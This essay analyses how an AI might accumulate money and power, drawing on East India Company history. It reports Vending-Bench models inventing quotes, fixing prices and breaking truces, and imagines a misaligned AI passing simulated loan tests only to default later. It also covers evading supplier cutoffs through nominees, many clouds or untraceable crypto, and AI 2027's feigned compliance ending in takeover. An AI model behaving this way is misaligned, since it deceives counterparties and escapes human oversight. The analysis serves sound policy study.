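Several US states have passed laws to keep things this way. A 2022 Idaho law denies legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals, natural features such as rivers, and inanimate objects. In 2023 North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognizing AI as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

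The Ohio bill addresses a gap that the simpler bans leave open, which is that companies are already persons. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, that American law might let software control a company with no people in it. An LLC, or limited liability company, usually has members, who own it, and an operating agreement, which sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern's method goes roughly like this:

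1. Someone founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members and the agreement still in force.

Many states follow a model statute under which an LLC dissolves if it has no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could change. If he is right, the company can continue without members, and the software running it can own property, hire people and sue through it without being a legal person itself.

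Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that such companies would probably do best in crime, because the threat of prison does not deter software. He thought governments would struggle to stop them. American states don't reliably know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. States that compete for registration fees also have little reason to be strict.

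Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, replied that Bayern had read the statutes too literally. Legislators wrote them for businesses with owners, and a judge who faced an ownerless company run by software would probably look for a way to dissolve it. No major court ruling seems to have settled the matter. A more practical problem for LoPucki's critics is that an AI needs only one willing person to remain a member on paper and do as it says.

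Such a person would be a nominee, someone who owns a thing on paper for another's benefit, which is an old arrangement. American banks also have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it, so even Bayern's company would probably need a nominee or cryptocurrency. But a nominee who legally owns the company can change their mind and take the money, so the AI would need some hold over them, most obviously regular pay.

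### What a lender would want to know

Luna has applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report and doesn't give the outcome. Luna alone would have been a weaker debtor than Andon Labs, on which the landlord could rely. The lease alone commits the tenant to $270,000 over three years, and Luna's whole budget would have covered about thirteen months of it.

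Lenders trusted the chartered companies because they had a lasting identity, assets that could be seized, a court that could bind them, a record of repayment and a future worth protecting. An AI borrowing on its own account would be weak on all five, and identity may be the hardest to fix. By the end of 2025 Claudius had run on three different versions of Claude, so anyone who lent to it in the spring would have had to collect from a different model by the winter. Developers also retrain models, which can change what they are inclined to do, including whether they honour old debts.

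An AI borrower might also forget when a repayment is due. In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan 2026).

Copying an AI makes it unclear who owes a debt. If one copy signs for a loan and passes the cash to another, the lender has a claim on a borrower with nothing. But copies could also make default more expensive. Suppose a thousand copies each gain $10,000 a year from being able to borrow, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A copy that defaults loses future gains worth about $100,000 if lenders cut off only that copy, but the group loses about $100 million if lenders cut off all thousand. The larger loss is a strong reason to repay, provided the copies care about one another's prospects and lenders can recognize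 them all.

The best evidence on whether AI agents keep their promises comes from the competitive version of Vending-Bench. Claude Opus 5, which made the most money, invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also joined price agreements with its competitors and broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, another Claude model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so it could dictate that competitor's prices.

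Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen in its predecessors, though it still fixed prices sometimes, and that it earned less. Three models from one developer are too few to establish that honesty lowers earnings. The prompt also matters, since Andon Labs has told models in these tests to do whatever it takes to maximize their balance. And the simulation ends after a year, when a good reputation becomes worthless. A bank would still notice that the highest earner was the least reliable partner, and that nobody had trained it to cheat lenders in particular.

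Lenders could protect themselves by monitoring the AI's conduct, but monitoring takes people's time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify what agents have done, and to accept liability for it, will limit an economy full of autonomous agents. They expect high profits for firms that can insure an AI's work. They also doubt that AI can do the checking, because systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors, as Claudius and its manager did.

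An AI is easier to examine than a human borrower in one respect: a lender that has the model and its instructions could run a copy through a thousand simulated loans and count the defaults. This would catch careless borrowers and some dishonest ones. It would be least useful against a misaligned AI that recognized the test and repaid every simulated loan, but planned to default when the stakes were real. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its code.

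Security for the loan avoids this problem because it works whatever the borrower intends. A lender breaks even when

*p(1 + i) + (1 − p)c = 1 + s*

where *p* is the chance of repayment, *i* the interest rate, *c* the share of the loan it recovers after a default and *s* the return on a safe investment. If the AI has a 70 per cent chance of repaying and a safe investment pays 5 per cent, the lender must charge 50 per cent interest on an unsecured loan. If it can recover half its money, it can charge 29 per cent, and if it can recover nine-tenths, 11 per cent.

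The AI could offer this protection by putting assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and gives them to the lender if the AI doesn't pay. The third party could be a program on a cryptocurrency network. Such lending programs already exist and don't check the borrower's identity, but they normally require collateral worth more than the loan. Even an AI that had to lock up only $90 to borrow $100 would have just $10 more to spend than before. Lenders could instead take a claim on whatever the loan pays for, such as computer chips or vending machines. That would let the AI grow faster, but its most useful property would become the easiest to take away.

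Even 50 per cent interest wouldn't stop a sufficiently profitable AI. At that rate, the AI that doubled its capital every year would take less than two years longer to reach a tenth of world wealth than it would at 10 per cent. Finding nobody willing to lend would stop it, and that is more likely while it has no legal identity.

### Paying an AI to keep the peace

AIs have no legal identity, and some scholars would give them one to protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that a capable AI with its own goals has little to lose under present law, because it owns nothing and its makers can switch it off or retrain it. The AI and humans may then each do best by moving against the other first, even though both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, hold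 property and sue for harm done to them.

They think contract rights are the most important because trade makes both sides richer. If an AI can sell its work and keep the proceeds, both it and its customers have something to lose from a conflict. Trade can also start small and continue in many steps, so neither side has to trust the other with much at once. They think a promise of kind treatment would do less to prevent conflict, because people would have to give something up to keep it and would have no comparable reason to do so.

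The objection is that the income which gives an AI a reason to keep the peace can also pay for breaking it. Both effects fit in one inequality. An AI prefers peace if

*v > p × V*

where *v* is what it expects to gain by living under the law, *V* is what it would gain from a successful takeover and *p* is its chance of success, assuming that failure leaves it with nothing. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of working. An AI without rights that expects 10 from peace will try it. If rights raise the value of peace to 40, it won't. But if the money it earns also raises its chance of success to 50 per cent, it will try after all, and with more resources than before.

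Patel's example of the East India Company applies here too, since trading rights did not stop the Company from taking Bengal. Salib and Goldstein could reply that the Company risked little there because the Mughals could not reach its home or its shareholders, whereas human courts could reach most of an AI's property and computers. They could also accept limits, such as a cap on what an AI may own or a ban on buying weapons. A cap lowers both *p* and *v*, so a strict one would remove much of the reason for granting the rights.

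An AI might also not believe an offer of property rights. Rights that a legislature can cancel at its next session are worth less than they appear, and the states that have legislated so far have moved away from granting them. An AI would have to judge whether governments keep their word, much as lenders once judged the Stuart kings.

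## What lenders, hosts and governments could stop

An AI that has to rent computers and rely on others to hold its money can lose access to both if those providers stop serving it. This is some reassurance against a takeover by accumulating resources. But the East India Company also depended on bankers in India, investors and ministers in London, and the Indian rulers on whose land it traded, all of whom could refuse it. It conquered India even though some of them refused at times when this hurt the Company.

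### The bankers of Murshidabad

The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers in Bengal, had the best chance of any lenders of holding the Company back. According to Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth Family*, the firm's founder, Manik Chand, followed the provincial treasury to the new capital, Murshidabad, in 1704. In 1723 the Mughal emperor gave Manik Chand's nephew the family title, which means "banker of the world". Landlords paid their taxes through the firm, and the nawab, Bengal's ruler, used it to send the emperor's share to Delhi. From 1718 the firm also controlled the mint, where European traders' silver was made into coin.

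The Company borrowed about 400,000 rupees a year from the family between 1718 and 1730, according to Outlook India. Branch (2016) argues in *Calcutta and J.Z. Holwell, a Man on the Periphery* that the bankers intimidated the Company because its business in Bengal would have stopped without their loans.

The bankers used their power to change rulers. They had helped Alivardi Khan take the throne in 1740, and he treated them well. His grandson Siraj-ud-Daula succeeded him in 1756 and demanded 30 million rupees from them. When the head of the family, Mahtab Rai, told him it was impossible, Siraj struck him. By the following spring the family was plotting with one of Siraj's generals, Mir Jafar, to replace Siraj, and wanted the Company's soldiers to help.

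By 1 May 1757, the Company's committee in Bengal had resolved to join the plot. Far Outliers (2020), a blog reproducing a book's account of the bargaining, puts the promised reward at 28 million rupees, or about £3 million. The Lowy Institute, reviewing Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*, says the bankers paid over £4 million. The Week cites a chronicler's figure of 30 million rupees but notes that he may have exaggerated. Even 28 million rupees was seventy times what the Company used to borrow from the banking family in a year. Much of it was payable only if the plot succeeded, so the Company was fighting for a share of the gains.

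Accounts differ on whether the bankers or the British led the plot. Jean Law, who ran the French trading post near Murshidabad, called the bankers the movers of the revolution and thought the English could not have managed it without them. The historian Sushil Chaudhury, in The Daily Star's *The Road to Plassey*, argues that the British engineered the plot and had to keep pushing the Indian conspirators. William Watts, the Company's agent at court, expected the conspirators to "stand neutral, and wait the event of a battle". Two days before Plassey, Robert Clive still didn't know what Mir Jafar would do, and suggested inviting the Marathas in instead.

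If Chaudhury is right, a refusal by the bankers might not have saved Siraj, because the Company would have looked for other partners. His evidence also suggests that the Company needed very little from the partners it had, since it was enough for most of Siraj's army to stand aside at Plassey. An AI might likewise need the people around it only to wait and see who wins.

The bankers seem to have thought they were hiring the Company for temporary help. "They thought the British would go away," the historian Lakshmi Subramanian told The Week. They expected the Company to intervene and then leave, as the Marathas had. For about three years the arrangement seemed to work for them. Mir Jafar became nawab and depended on the banking family so heavily that Banglapedia calls them the real rulers of the country.

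In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who wanted to rule for himself. In the spring of 1763, expecting war with the British, he had Mahtab Rai and his cousin Swarup Chand seized and brought to his fortress at Monghyr. The biography *Mir Qasim* explains that he remembered their part in the plots of 1757 and 1760 and feared another, and that holding them also gave him access to their fortune. The Company's governor, Henry Vansittart, protested that this broke an agreement. Mir Qasim replied that the English carried off his officials every day, so summoning two of his dependants was hardly a breach of faith. He had both men killed later that year, according to Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth*.

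The Jagat Seths remained the Company's bankers for some years, but the Company had collected Bengal's taxes itself since 1765, and it moved the treasury to Calcutta in 1773. In 1782 it gave the government's banking to the rival house of Gopaldas. By the time of Wellesley's wars, banks were competing to supply the Company's army with cash, and two Benares houses asked to be preferred over the others. The Jagat Seths had been powerful enough to refuse the Company on their own but had used that power to help it win Bengal, and none of the later bankers could have stopped it alone.

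### Rulers who could withdraw permission

The Company's ports were on other people's land. Branch describes how Job Charnock, the Company's chief in Bengal, fought the nawab in the 1680s. He had too few men to win on land but enough ships to block foreign trade. In 1690 the two sides compromised, and the Company got a permanent port at three villages that became Calcutta, where it began building a fort in 1696. In 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar exempted the Company's trade from Bengal's taxes, after a surgeon travelling with its envoys cured him of a serious illness.

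Siraj tried to reverse some of this. In 1756 he ordered the Europeans to pull down their new fortifications. The French sent a polite petition and presents for his inspectors, and he left them alone. The British defied him, so he captured Calcutta in June. This shut the Company out of its main settlement in Bengal for about half a year and was the most effective refusal it met from any host there. But Siraj ruled only Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, and the Company had another base at Madras, far down the coast. Ships and troops from Madras retook Calcutta in January 1757.

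The Company's employees traded privately inside Bengal without paying duties, which gave them a large advantage over Indian merchants. In March 1763 Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everybody for two years. The British kept every right they had, but Indian merchants could now undersell them. The Company's council in Calcutta treated this as an attack on its privileges. Both sides were already arming, and in June the Company's chief at Patna, William Ellis, started the war by seizing the city.

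*Mir Qasim* argues that the nawab had been planning to break free of the British since he took power, contrary to the popular picture of a ruler who only wanted fair trade. Whatever his aim, he fought the war with an army about four times the size of the Company's, and the treasure he carried off in defeat was worth perhaps £5 million. Ellis could barely pay his soldiers, and the nawab's agents were luring them away with higher wages. Yet within months Mir Qasim had lost every important town in Bengal and Bihar. His generals quarrelled, and he had the most able survivor murdered because of a rumour.

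This fits the capital-mobilization model poorly, because the side with the money lost. It fits the capability-superiority model better, at least for these early years, when the Company had the more disciplined army. It also shows how fast a host can lose the power to refuse. The nawab was able to drive the Company out of Calcutta in 1756, but seven years later a later nawab could not change his own taxes without a war.

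### What London bought with its rescues

The Company's home lenders refused it at a much worse moment. In June 1772 the London bank Neale, James, Fordyce and Down collapsed, and one of its partners, Alexander Fordyce, fled to France. According to van der Geest, historians usually blame the £300,000 the bank had lost speculating in Company stock. Panic spread through the credit markets, and the Company was badly placed to survive it. A famine had devastated Bengal in 1770, and the Company owed the government £400,000 a year under a 1767 agreement that gave the state a share of its gains. It also held 15 million pounds in weight of unsold tea according to History Home's *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, or 18 million according to American Heritage's *1772 Two Hundred and Twenty Five Years Ago*.

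On 29 October 1772 the Bank of England refused to renew the Company's loan. The refusal immediately forced the Company to ask Parliament for money and accept its terms. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million at 4 per cent and suspended the Company's yearly payment of £400,000 until it had repaid the loan. In return, Parliament limited the dividend to 6 per cent. The Regulating Act of the same year created a Governor-General and council for Bengal, named the first holders of those posts, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India.

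The terms were generous. Interest on the loan came to £56,000 a year, so the Company paid the government £344,000 less each year than before. Cutting the dividend on its £3.2 million of share capital from the peak of 12.5 per cent saved another £208,000 a year. Together, these changes left the Company with about £550,000 a year more cash than if it had kept up both payments. An article from the University of Cambridge fairly describes the government as seizing an opportunity to take partial control of the Company, but the Company gained financially in return.

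Parliament had reasons to keep the East India Company going. The Lowy Institute calls the Company "too big to fail" and says it eventually accounted for half of Britain's trade. Ministers who closed it would also have given up the state's claim on Bengal's revenue. *From Ledger to Budget* describes the members of Parliament and prime ministers who decided its fate as deeply involved in its finances after 1767.

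Later acts followed the same pattern:

| Year | What the Company or its shareholders got | What the state got |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A loan of £1.4 million and relief from £400,000 a year | A limit on dividends, a say in who governed Bengal, sight of the Company's letters |
| 1784 | A cut in the tea duty from about 119 per cent to 12.5 per cent, which greatly increased sales | A Board of Control that could overrule the directors on war, taxes and government |
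| 1813 | Twenty more years of ruling India, with the monopoly of trade with China | An end to the monopoly of most trade with India |
| 1833 | Twenty more years of ruling India, with dividends of 10.5 per cent paid from Indian taxes | An end to all the Company's trade, with India held in trust for the Crown |
| 1858 | The same dividends until 1874 | Direct rule of India |

Conquest in India continued after Parliament tightened its control over the Company. The India Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest there were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It forbade the Governor-General to start a war without orders from London, unless an enemy was attacking or preparing to attack the British or their allies. The Company then took half of Mysore's territory in 1792, killed Tipu Sultan in 1799 and defeated the Marathas in 1803 and 1818. A letter to London and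 its reply took most of a year, and the Governor-General judged whether an attack was coming. The exception for allies was wide enough to cover Wellesley's war against the Marathas in 1803.

London did restrain the Company once, partly for financial reasons. The Company's debt in India more than tripled between 1798 and 1806, mostly under Wellesley. In 1805 the government and directors replaced him with Lord Cornwallis, who had orders to make peace. Cornwallis's successor gave some land back, but the peace with the Marathas lasted only about twelve years.

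The shareholders had little reason to object to any of this, because from 1834 they received £630,000 a year from Indian taxes, whatever happened in India. That came to about £25 million over forty years, and in 1874 the government bought out their £6 million of stock for £12 million.

The Company's rule ended because of a rebellion, not because of its creditors. After the uprising of 1857, which began in the Company's own army, Parliament transferred India to the Crown. The Company had once had twice as many soldiers as the British army, but it resisted only with a petition, drafted by John Stuart Mill, one of its officials. Its directors, shareholders and senior officers were British subjects with homes and savings in Britain, and Parliament had chosen or approved its governors for decades. The control that the state had bought over eighty-five years did eventually let it abolish the Company,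 but far too late to save any of the kingdoms the Company had conquered.

### Who supplies an AI

An AI depends more on its suppliers than the Company did, because it can't run without a computer. The Company could last months without a new loan, but a cloud firm can close an account in minutes, which stops whatever was running there.

The AI's answer would be to run a copy somewhere else. Calcutta's fall did not finish the Company because it also had Madras, and an AI with accounts at several cloud firms would be similarly hard to evict. Suppose it needs only one seller, and each of *n* sellers independently refuses with probability *q*. Then

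*chance that all refuse = qⁿ*

If there are three sellers and each is independently 90 per cent likely to refuse an AI, all three will refuse 73 per cent of the time. With twenty sellers, that falls to 12 per cent. Refusal therefore works best where sellers are few, as with the most advanced chips, which a handful of companies design and make. Many more firms rent chips out, so an AI that earns money can rent them instead of buying.

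Banks and payment firms could freeze an AI's money or stop moving it. A company registry could strike off the company that holds its property. Electricity suppliers and data centre landlords matter less at first, since an AI that rents computers never deals with them. They would matter a lot if it built its own data centre, because a large one needs a grid connection that can take years to arrange, and the AI could not hide the data centre or move it quickly.

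Governments, however, can order all of these parties to act together. If everybody obeys, the number of sellers no longer matters in the formula. But one government's order does not reach sellers abroad, which was Siraj's difficulty with Madras.

### Checks on who is buying

A supplier can only cut off a customer it has identified, and few rules require cloud firms to identify theirs. In January 2021 an American executive order told the Commerce Department to make cloud firms verify their foreign customers' identities. Three years later the department proposed a rule that would also have made them report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models, but it had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify anyone buying enough computing power to train a very large model,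 but the governor vetoed it. In practice, cloud firms mostly rely on the customer's payment card, so the bank that issued the card has checked the customer's identity.

Rules are stricter for stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027, brings issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. They will have to verify their customers and be able to freeze tokens when the law requires it. In the European Union, firms that transfer crypto-assets have had to pass on the names of payer and payee since December 2024. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a wallet he says is his own, the firm must check that he controls it.

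These rules apply where tokens enter and leave the regulated system. In between, people can pass tokens from one private wallet to another, and software can create a wallet in a fraction of a second without giving a name. An AI could therefore hold stablecoins and pay other software with them fairly anonymously. But issuers can freeze tokens in any wallet, named or not. In August 2022 the issuer Circle froze the tokens in wallets belonging to Tornado Cash, a service for disguising the source of payments, as soon as the US Treasury sanctioned it. An AI could avoid this risk by holding bitcoin, which has no issuer, but it would then be exposed to changes in bitcoin's price.

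Checks on AI agents themselves are new and mostly voluntary. Mastercard announced in April 2025 that agents would have to register before paying through its Agent Pay system. In October 2025 Visa published a protocol in which agents sign their requests so that shops can tell approved agents from unknown bots. Both schemes mainly establish which customer an agent is buying for, so they would do little to stop a misaligned agent that a real customer had authorized.

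Since November 2025, Britain has required new company directors to prove their identity, and it gave existing directors a year to do so. In the United States, by contrast, the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from a law that would have made them report who ultimately owns or controls them.

All of these checks require a person, so they would be a serious obstacle to an AI acting alone but only a small one to an AI with a human nominee. They would still give investigators the nominee's name, which may make nominees harder to recruit.

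### Whether suppliers would give up the profit

Firms sometimes drop customers quickly. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables, Amazon, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa all stopped serving it within about a week, without waiting for a court order. In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia ten days after the invasion of Ukraine, though each earned about 4 per cent of its revenue there.

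These customers were notorious, and in both cases politicians were pressing for action. But an AI quietly accumulating money would look like a good customer, as the Company did to the bankers of Benares. Both targets also survived being cut off. WikiLeaks collected donations in bitcoin, and Russians kept using their cards at home because the state had built its own payment network after 2014.

A supplier's choice in a quieter case depends on what it would lose and whether refusing would change anything. If it considers only its own interest, it refuses when

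*(1 − r) × L > m*

where *m* is its profit from the AI, *L* is the loss it expects to suffer itself if the AI goes on growing, and *r* is the chance that a competitor takes the business. Suppose a cloud firm earns $5 million a year from the AI. It thinks that there is a 1 per cent chance of the AI doing $100 billion of damage, and that 1 per cent of the damage would fall on the firm, so *L* is $10 million. If a competitor is 90 per cent likely to step in, refusing saves the firm only $1 million, and it keeps selling. If no competitor could step in, refusing would save it $10 million, and it would stop.

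A government that forbids every firm to sell changes *r*, and one that makes sellers pay for the damage raises *L*. Neither policy changes the firm's opinion of the AI. Making sellers pay might be easier to do early, since ministers would not have to decide which customers were dangerous.

The Jagat Seths' case was worse than this formula allows, because they expected to gain from the Company's success. They feared their own ruler and saw a foreign army as protection. A bank that feared a hostile government, or a country that feared its neighbour, might similarly see a powerful AI as an ally. *L* would then be negative, and the bank or country would keep selling even if it had no competitors.

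Refusal is also easiest early on, when dropping a small customer costs a supplier almost nothing, but few people would see a reason to do it then. By the time the danger is plain, the AI may employ thousands of people and pay a lot of tax. Ministers would then face something like Parliament's choice in 1773, and would be tempted to settle for closer supervision and a share of the income. Parliament's bargain worked, slowly, because the people who ran the Company could be recalled, sued or jailed. Supervising an AI would require comparable power over it, such as control of every computer it runs on, and a government would have to get that power before it came to depend on the revenue.

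## How a borrower outgrows its lenders

Parliament could set terms for the East India Company in 1773 because the Company had run out of cash in London. In Bengal, however, the Company had been collecting the taxes since 1765, when the *diwani* gave it control of the province's finances in exchange for an allowance to the nawab and his court. The nawab, whose permission the Company had once needed, now depended on it for his income.

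### What the taxes of Bengal paid for

Until 1757 the Company paid for Indian goods with silver and gold from Europe. Once it collected taxes in India, it could pay with those. If a village paid the Company 100 rupees in land tax and sold it cloth for 40 rupees, the village got back 40 of its own rupees instead of 40 rupees of new silver from abroad, and the Company got the cloth without spending any money it had brought to India.

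Indian nationalists later called this the drain of wealth. Nogues-Marco (2020), in *Measuring Colonial Extraction*, used the Company's own budgets to estimate its size. She explains that private merchants could draw on the taxes too. A London merchant who wanted Indian goods didn't have to ship silver, because the Company paid the seller in India out of its tax money and took a bill that the merchant settled in London. This moved tax money to Britain.

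The historian Javier Cuenca-Esteban, whose figures she uses, estimates that between 1758 and 1815 Britain received goods from India and China worth at least £30 million more than everything it sent in return. That is about half a million pounds a year, or a fourteenth of the Company's gross Indian revenue in 1787–88. The army cost £3.1 million that year, so far more of the tax money went to soldiers than to cargoes. The Company itself sent almost no silver to India after 1757, but British exports of bullion there still came to nearly £8 million over the period.

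The Company bought some of its cargoes on credit and paid the interest from Indian taxes. When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it had to decide which debts belonged to the trading business and which to the government of India. The politician Thomas Macaulay told the House of Commons that the difficulties were "not arithmetical, but political", and recommended a compromise. Parliament charged all the debts to India's taxpayers and freed the directors and shareholders from liability. Nogues-Marco estimates that the trading debts alone came to more than a tenth of India's yearly output.

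Her estimate is less certain than the legal arrangement. She treats Cuenca-Esteban's total for 1815 as the trading debt of that year. She then estimates other years by subtracting from that total the debt implied by the Company's recorded deficits, so an error in any of these figures would affect her results. Roy thinks the drain is hard to define and even harder to measure. But a lender in Calcutta could lend without knowing how much poorer the drain made India, as long as he knew that taxes would pay his interest, which the law guaranteed after 1833.

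### Landlords and lenders with something to lose

In 1793 the Governor-General, Lord Cornwallis, fixed Bengal's land tax forever. Under this Permanent Settlement, the *zamindars*, landlords who collected rent from peasants and tax for the state, owned their estates and could sell them or leave them to their heirs. They had to pay the same sum every year, and the Company could sell the estate of any who fell behind.

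According to an extract from Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* on the blog Isegoria, nearly half of Bengal's estates changed hands over the next few decades. Old Mughal families lost their land, and some of their former servants bought it at auction. Many of the new owners were Hindu bankers and traders who, in Dalrymple's account, were tying their interests to the Company's.

They had good reason to. A man who bought an estate at one of these auctions owned it only because the Company had sold it to him. If the Marathas had conquered Bengal, the previous family would have asked for its land back. The fixed tax gave him a further stake in Company rule. Suppose he collects 100 in rent and pays 90 in tax, leaving him 10. If peace and new farmland raise the rent to 120, his tax stays at 90 and his income triples to 30.

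The Company paid a high price by giving up any share of that growth. Its land revenue still rose from £6.6 million in 1792–93 to £10.8 million in 1802–03. Because Bengal's tax was fixed, most of the increase must have come from territory it acquired elsewhere. The settlement gave the Company a safe base and a strong reason to go on expanding.

The new landowning families, such as the Tagores, also lent the Company money, often at 10 to 12 per cent according to Dalrymple. This is well above the 6 or 7 per cent that Roy's totals imply. Perhaps some loans carried much higher rates than most of the debt, or one set of figures is misleading.

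Lending changed what these families wanted, because a lender whose interest came out of Bengal's taxes would lose his money if the Company lost Bengal. If the Company owed him 100 and was close to defeat, it would be worth lending another 10 as long as this raised his chance of recovering the 100 by more than ten percentage points, even if he never expected to get the 10 back. Large creditors therefore often keep lending to a borrower in trouble after others have refused.

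### No lender in particular

The Company still borrowed heavily, but no single lender could now stop its business, as the Jagat Seths once could have. By 1836, according to Nogues-Marco, Europeans living in India held £20.4 million of a registered debt of £27.6 million, and Indians held the rest. Many of the Europeans were the Company's own officials. It paid their salaries out of Indian taxes, and they lent part of the money back. Indian bankers may have held a larger share during the wars of 1803. Roy found that the Company raised nine-tenths of its war finance in India, but some of that may have come from Europeans living there.

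If every lender had refused at once, the Company would probably have cut its purchases of goods before it cut its army. The charters of 1793 and 1813 set the order in which its Indian revenue was to be spent after the costs of collecting taxes: the army and navy, interest to creditors in India, salaries and offices, and then goods to send home. In every year Nogues-Marco samples between 1787–88 and 1827–28, revenue covered the first three with money left over. In 1802–03 the surplus was £2.4 million.

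This weakens the case that loans decided the wars, but less than it first appears to. Her table shows one year in five and skips 1803 to 1806, when the Company was fighting the Marathas and its debt was rising fast. Her budgets also put military costs at 56 per cent of gross revenue in 1797–98, while Roy puts them at 81 per cent of revenue for the year before, presumably because the two count different things. And a treasury that borrows to buy cotton has more of its own money left for gunpowder. Without credit, the Company would probably have fought the 1803 war later or on a smaller scale, but it would have kept Bengal.

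### Where the threshold lies for an AI

A borrower passes the independence threshold when it can fund and supply itself without its lenders or hosts. The East India Company had become independent of Indian bankers and rulers by about 1800, but it never became independent of Parliament or of its Indian soldiers. In 1851 only 49,408 of the 289,529 men in its army were British, and a large part of the others rebelled six years later.

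A profitable AI might stop needing lenders early, since a business that doubles its money every year can soon pay for its own growth. It would still have to buy nearly everything from people, who make its chips, run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and lay the cables. Without robots to do this work, even an AI with a trillion dollars would stop running if those people stopped working.

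It need not be able to make everything itself to be safe from them, because machines last for a while. If a fraction *d* of its chips fail each year and it can manage with a share *f* of them, then

*years it can last = ln(f) ÷ ln(1 − d)*

If a tenth of its chips fail each year, an AI that needs only half of them can last about six and a half years without new ones. If its robots could build a working chip factory in four years, it would already be independent of chip makers, even before it had made any chips. If three-tenths failed each year, it would have less than two years, and the robots would finish the factory too late.

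The AI's other inputs would last for different lengths of time if their supply were cut off. Solar panels last for decades, whereas a gas-fired power station stops soon after its fuel supply does. So the AI is most vulnerable to losing the input that would run out soonest relative to the time the AI needs to replace it. Governments that wanted to keep an AI dependent would do better to monitor that input than the AI's bank balance.

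### Waiting for the robots

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with four colleagues in 2025, a misaligned AI behaves well until it no longer needs people. The story is fictional, but its writers aimed for accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that, when they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and their median estimates were somewhat later.

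In the darker of the story's two endings, an AI called Agent-5 has won the trust of the American government by the end of 2027. It might already be able to carry out a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. So it gives excellent advice, trades favours and mostly keeps to the rules. In 2028 America and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, open special economic zones where AIs plan the factories and nobody has to wait for permits. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Many human workers come for the high wages, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month, and most of their capacity goes into building more factories.

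At first the zones depend on everyone else. The writers estimate that a robot economy with no outside trade would double in about a year, and that trade shortens this as long as the zones can buy and strip down what people have already made. Later the zones make more for themselves and need more than people could supply. By 2029 a few people still make a living collecting old equipment and selling it to the robots as scrap. In mid-2030 the AI, by then a merger of the American and Chinese systems, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

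*AI 2027* says human control probably ended in December 2027, before the zones opened. People could still have turned the machines off then, but the politicians who would have had to give the order relied on the AI's advice and believed it was on their side. The Jagat Seths could also have refused until fairly late, but never wanted to. So a borrower can escape its lenders' control before it can supply itself, if the people who could stop it have come to depend on it.

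Today's world economy doubles about every twenty years. In the story, growth speeds up by one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirty times, so an economy doubles about every seven and a half months. At that rate, a robot economy that began at a hundredth of the size of the human one would need more than four years to catch up, but the story has only about two years between the first zones and the attack. The AI could take over before its economy caught up, and it gets a head start by converting car plants and other existing factories, as countries did in the Second World War. Even so, an AI that needed several more years would depend on people during that time.

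In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, says sceptics expect shortages of computing power to slow AI research, and the time needed to build factories and satisfy regulators to slow automation. The scenario uses special zones to get around the regulatory delay. Permits are among the few things in the scenario that a government can easily refuse, so the zones may matter more to the outcome than anything the AI invents.

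### States that no longer need their citizens

People could lose their influence over governments and markets without any AI planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. People influence them visibly by voting and choosing what to buy. Less visibly, armies need soldiers, firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, so those in charge have to keep people alive and fairly content. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, and household spending about 70 per cent.

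AI could gradually remove this need. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Once a skill looks likely to be automated, fewer people bother to learn it, so automating it becomes more worthwhile. A government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose wages bring in little tax. The companies can also spend profits on lobbying to keep things that way.

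Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. People might stay rich, through shares or welfare payments, while AIs decide what the economy produces. Or they might struggle to afford food because AIs outbid them for land and energy. In either case, states and firms cross the threshold and outgrow their dependence on the public. The diwani had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The East India Company needed far less goodwill from Bengal's rulers and merchants as a tax collector with an army than it had as a trading company.

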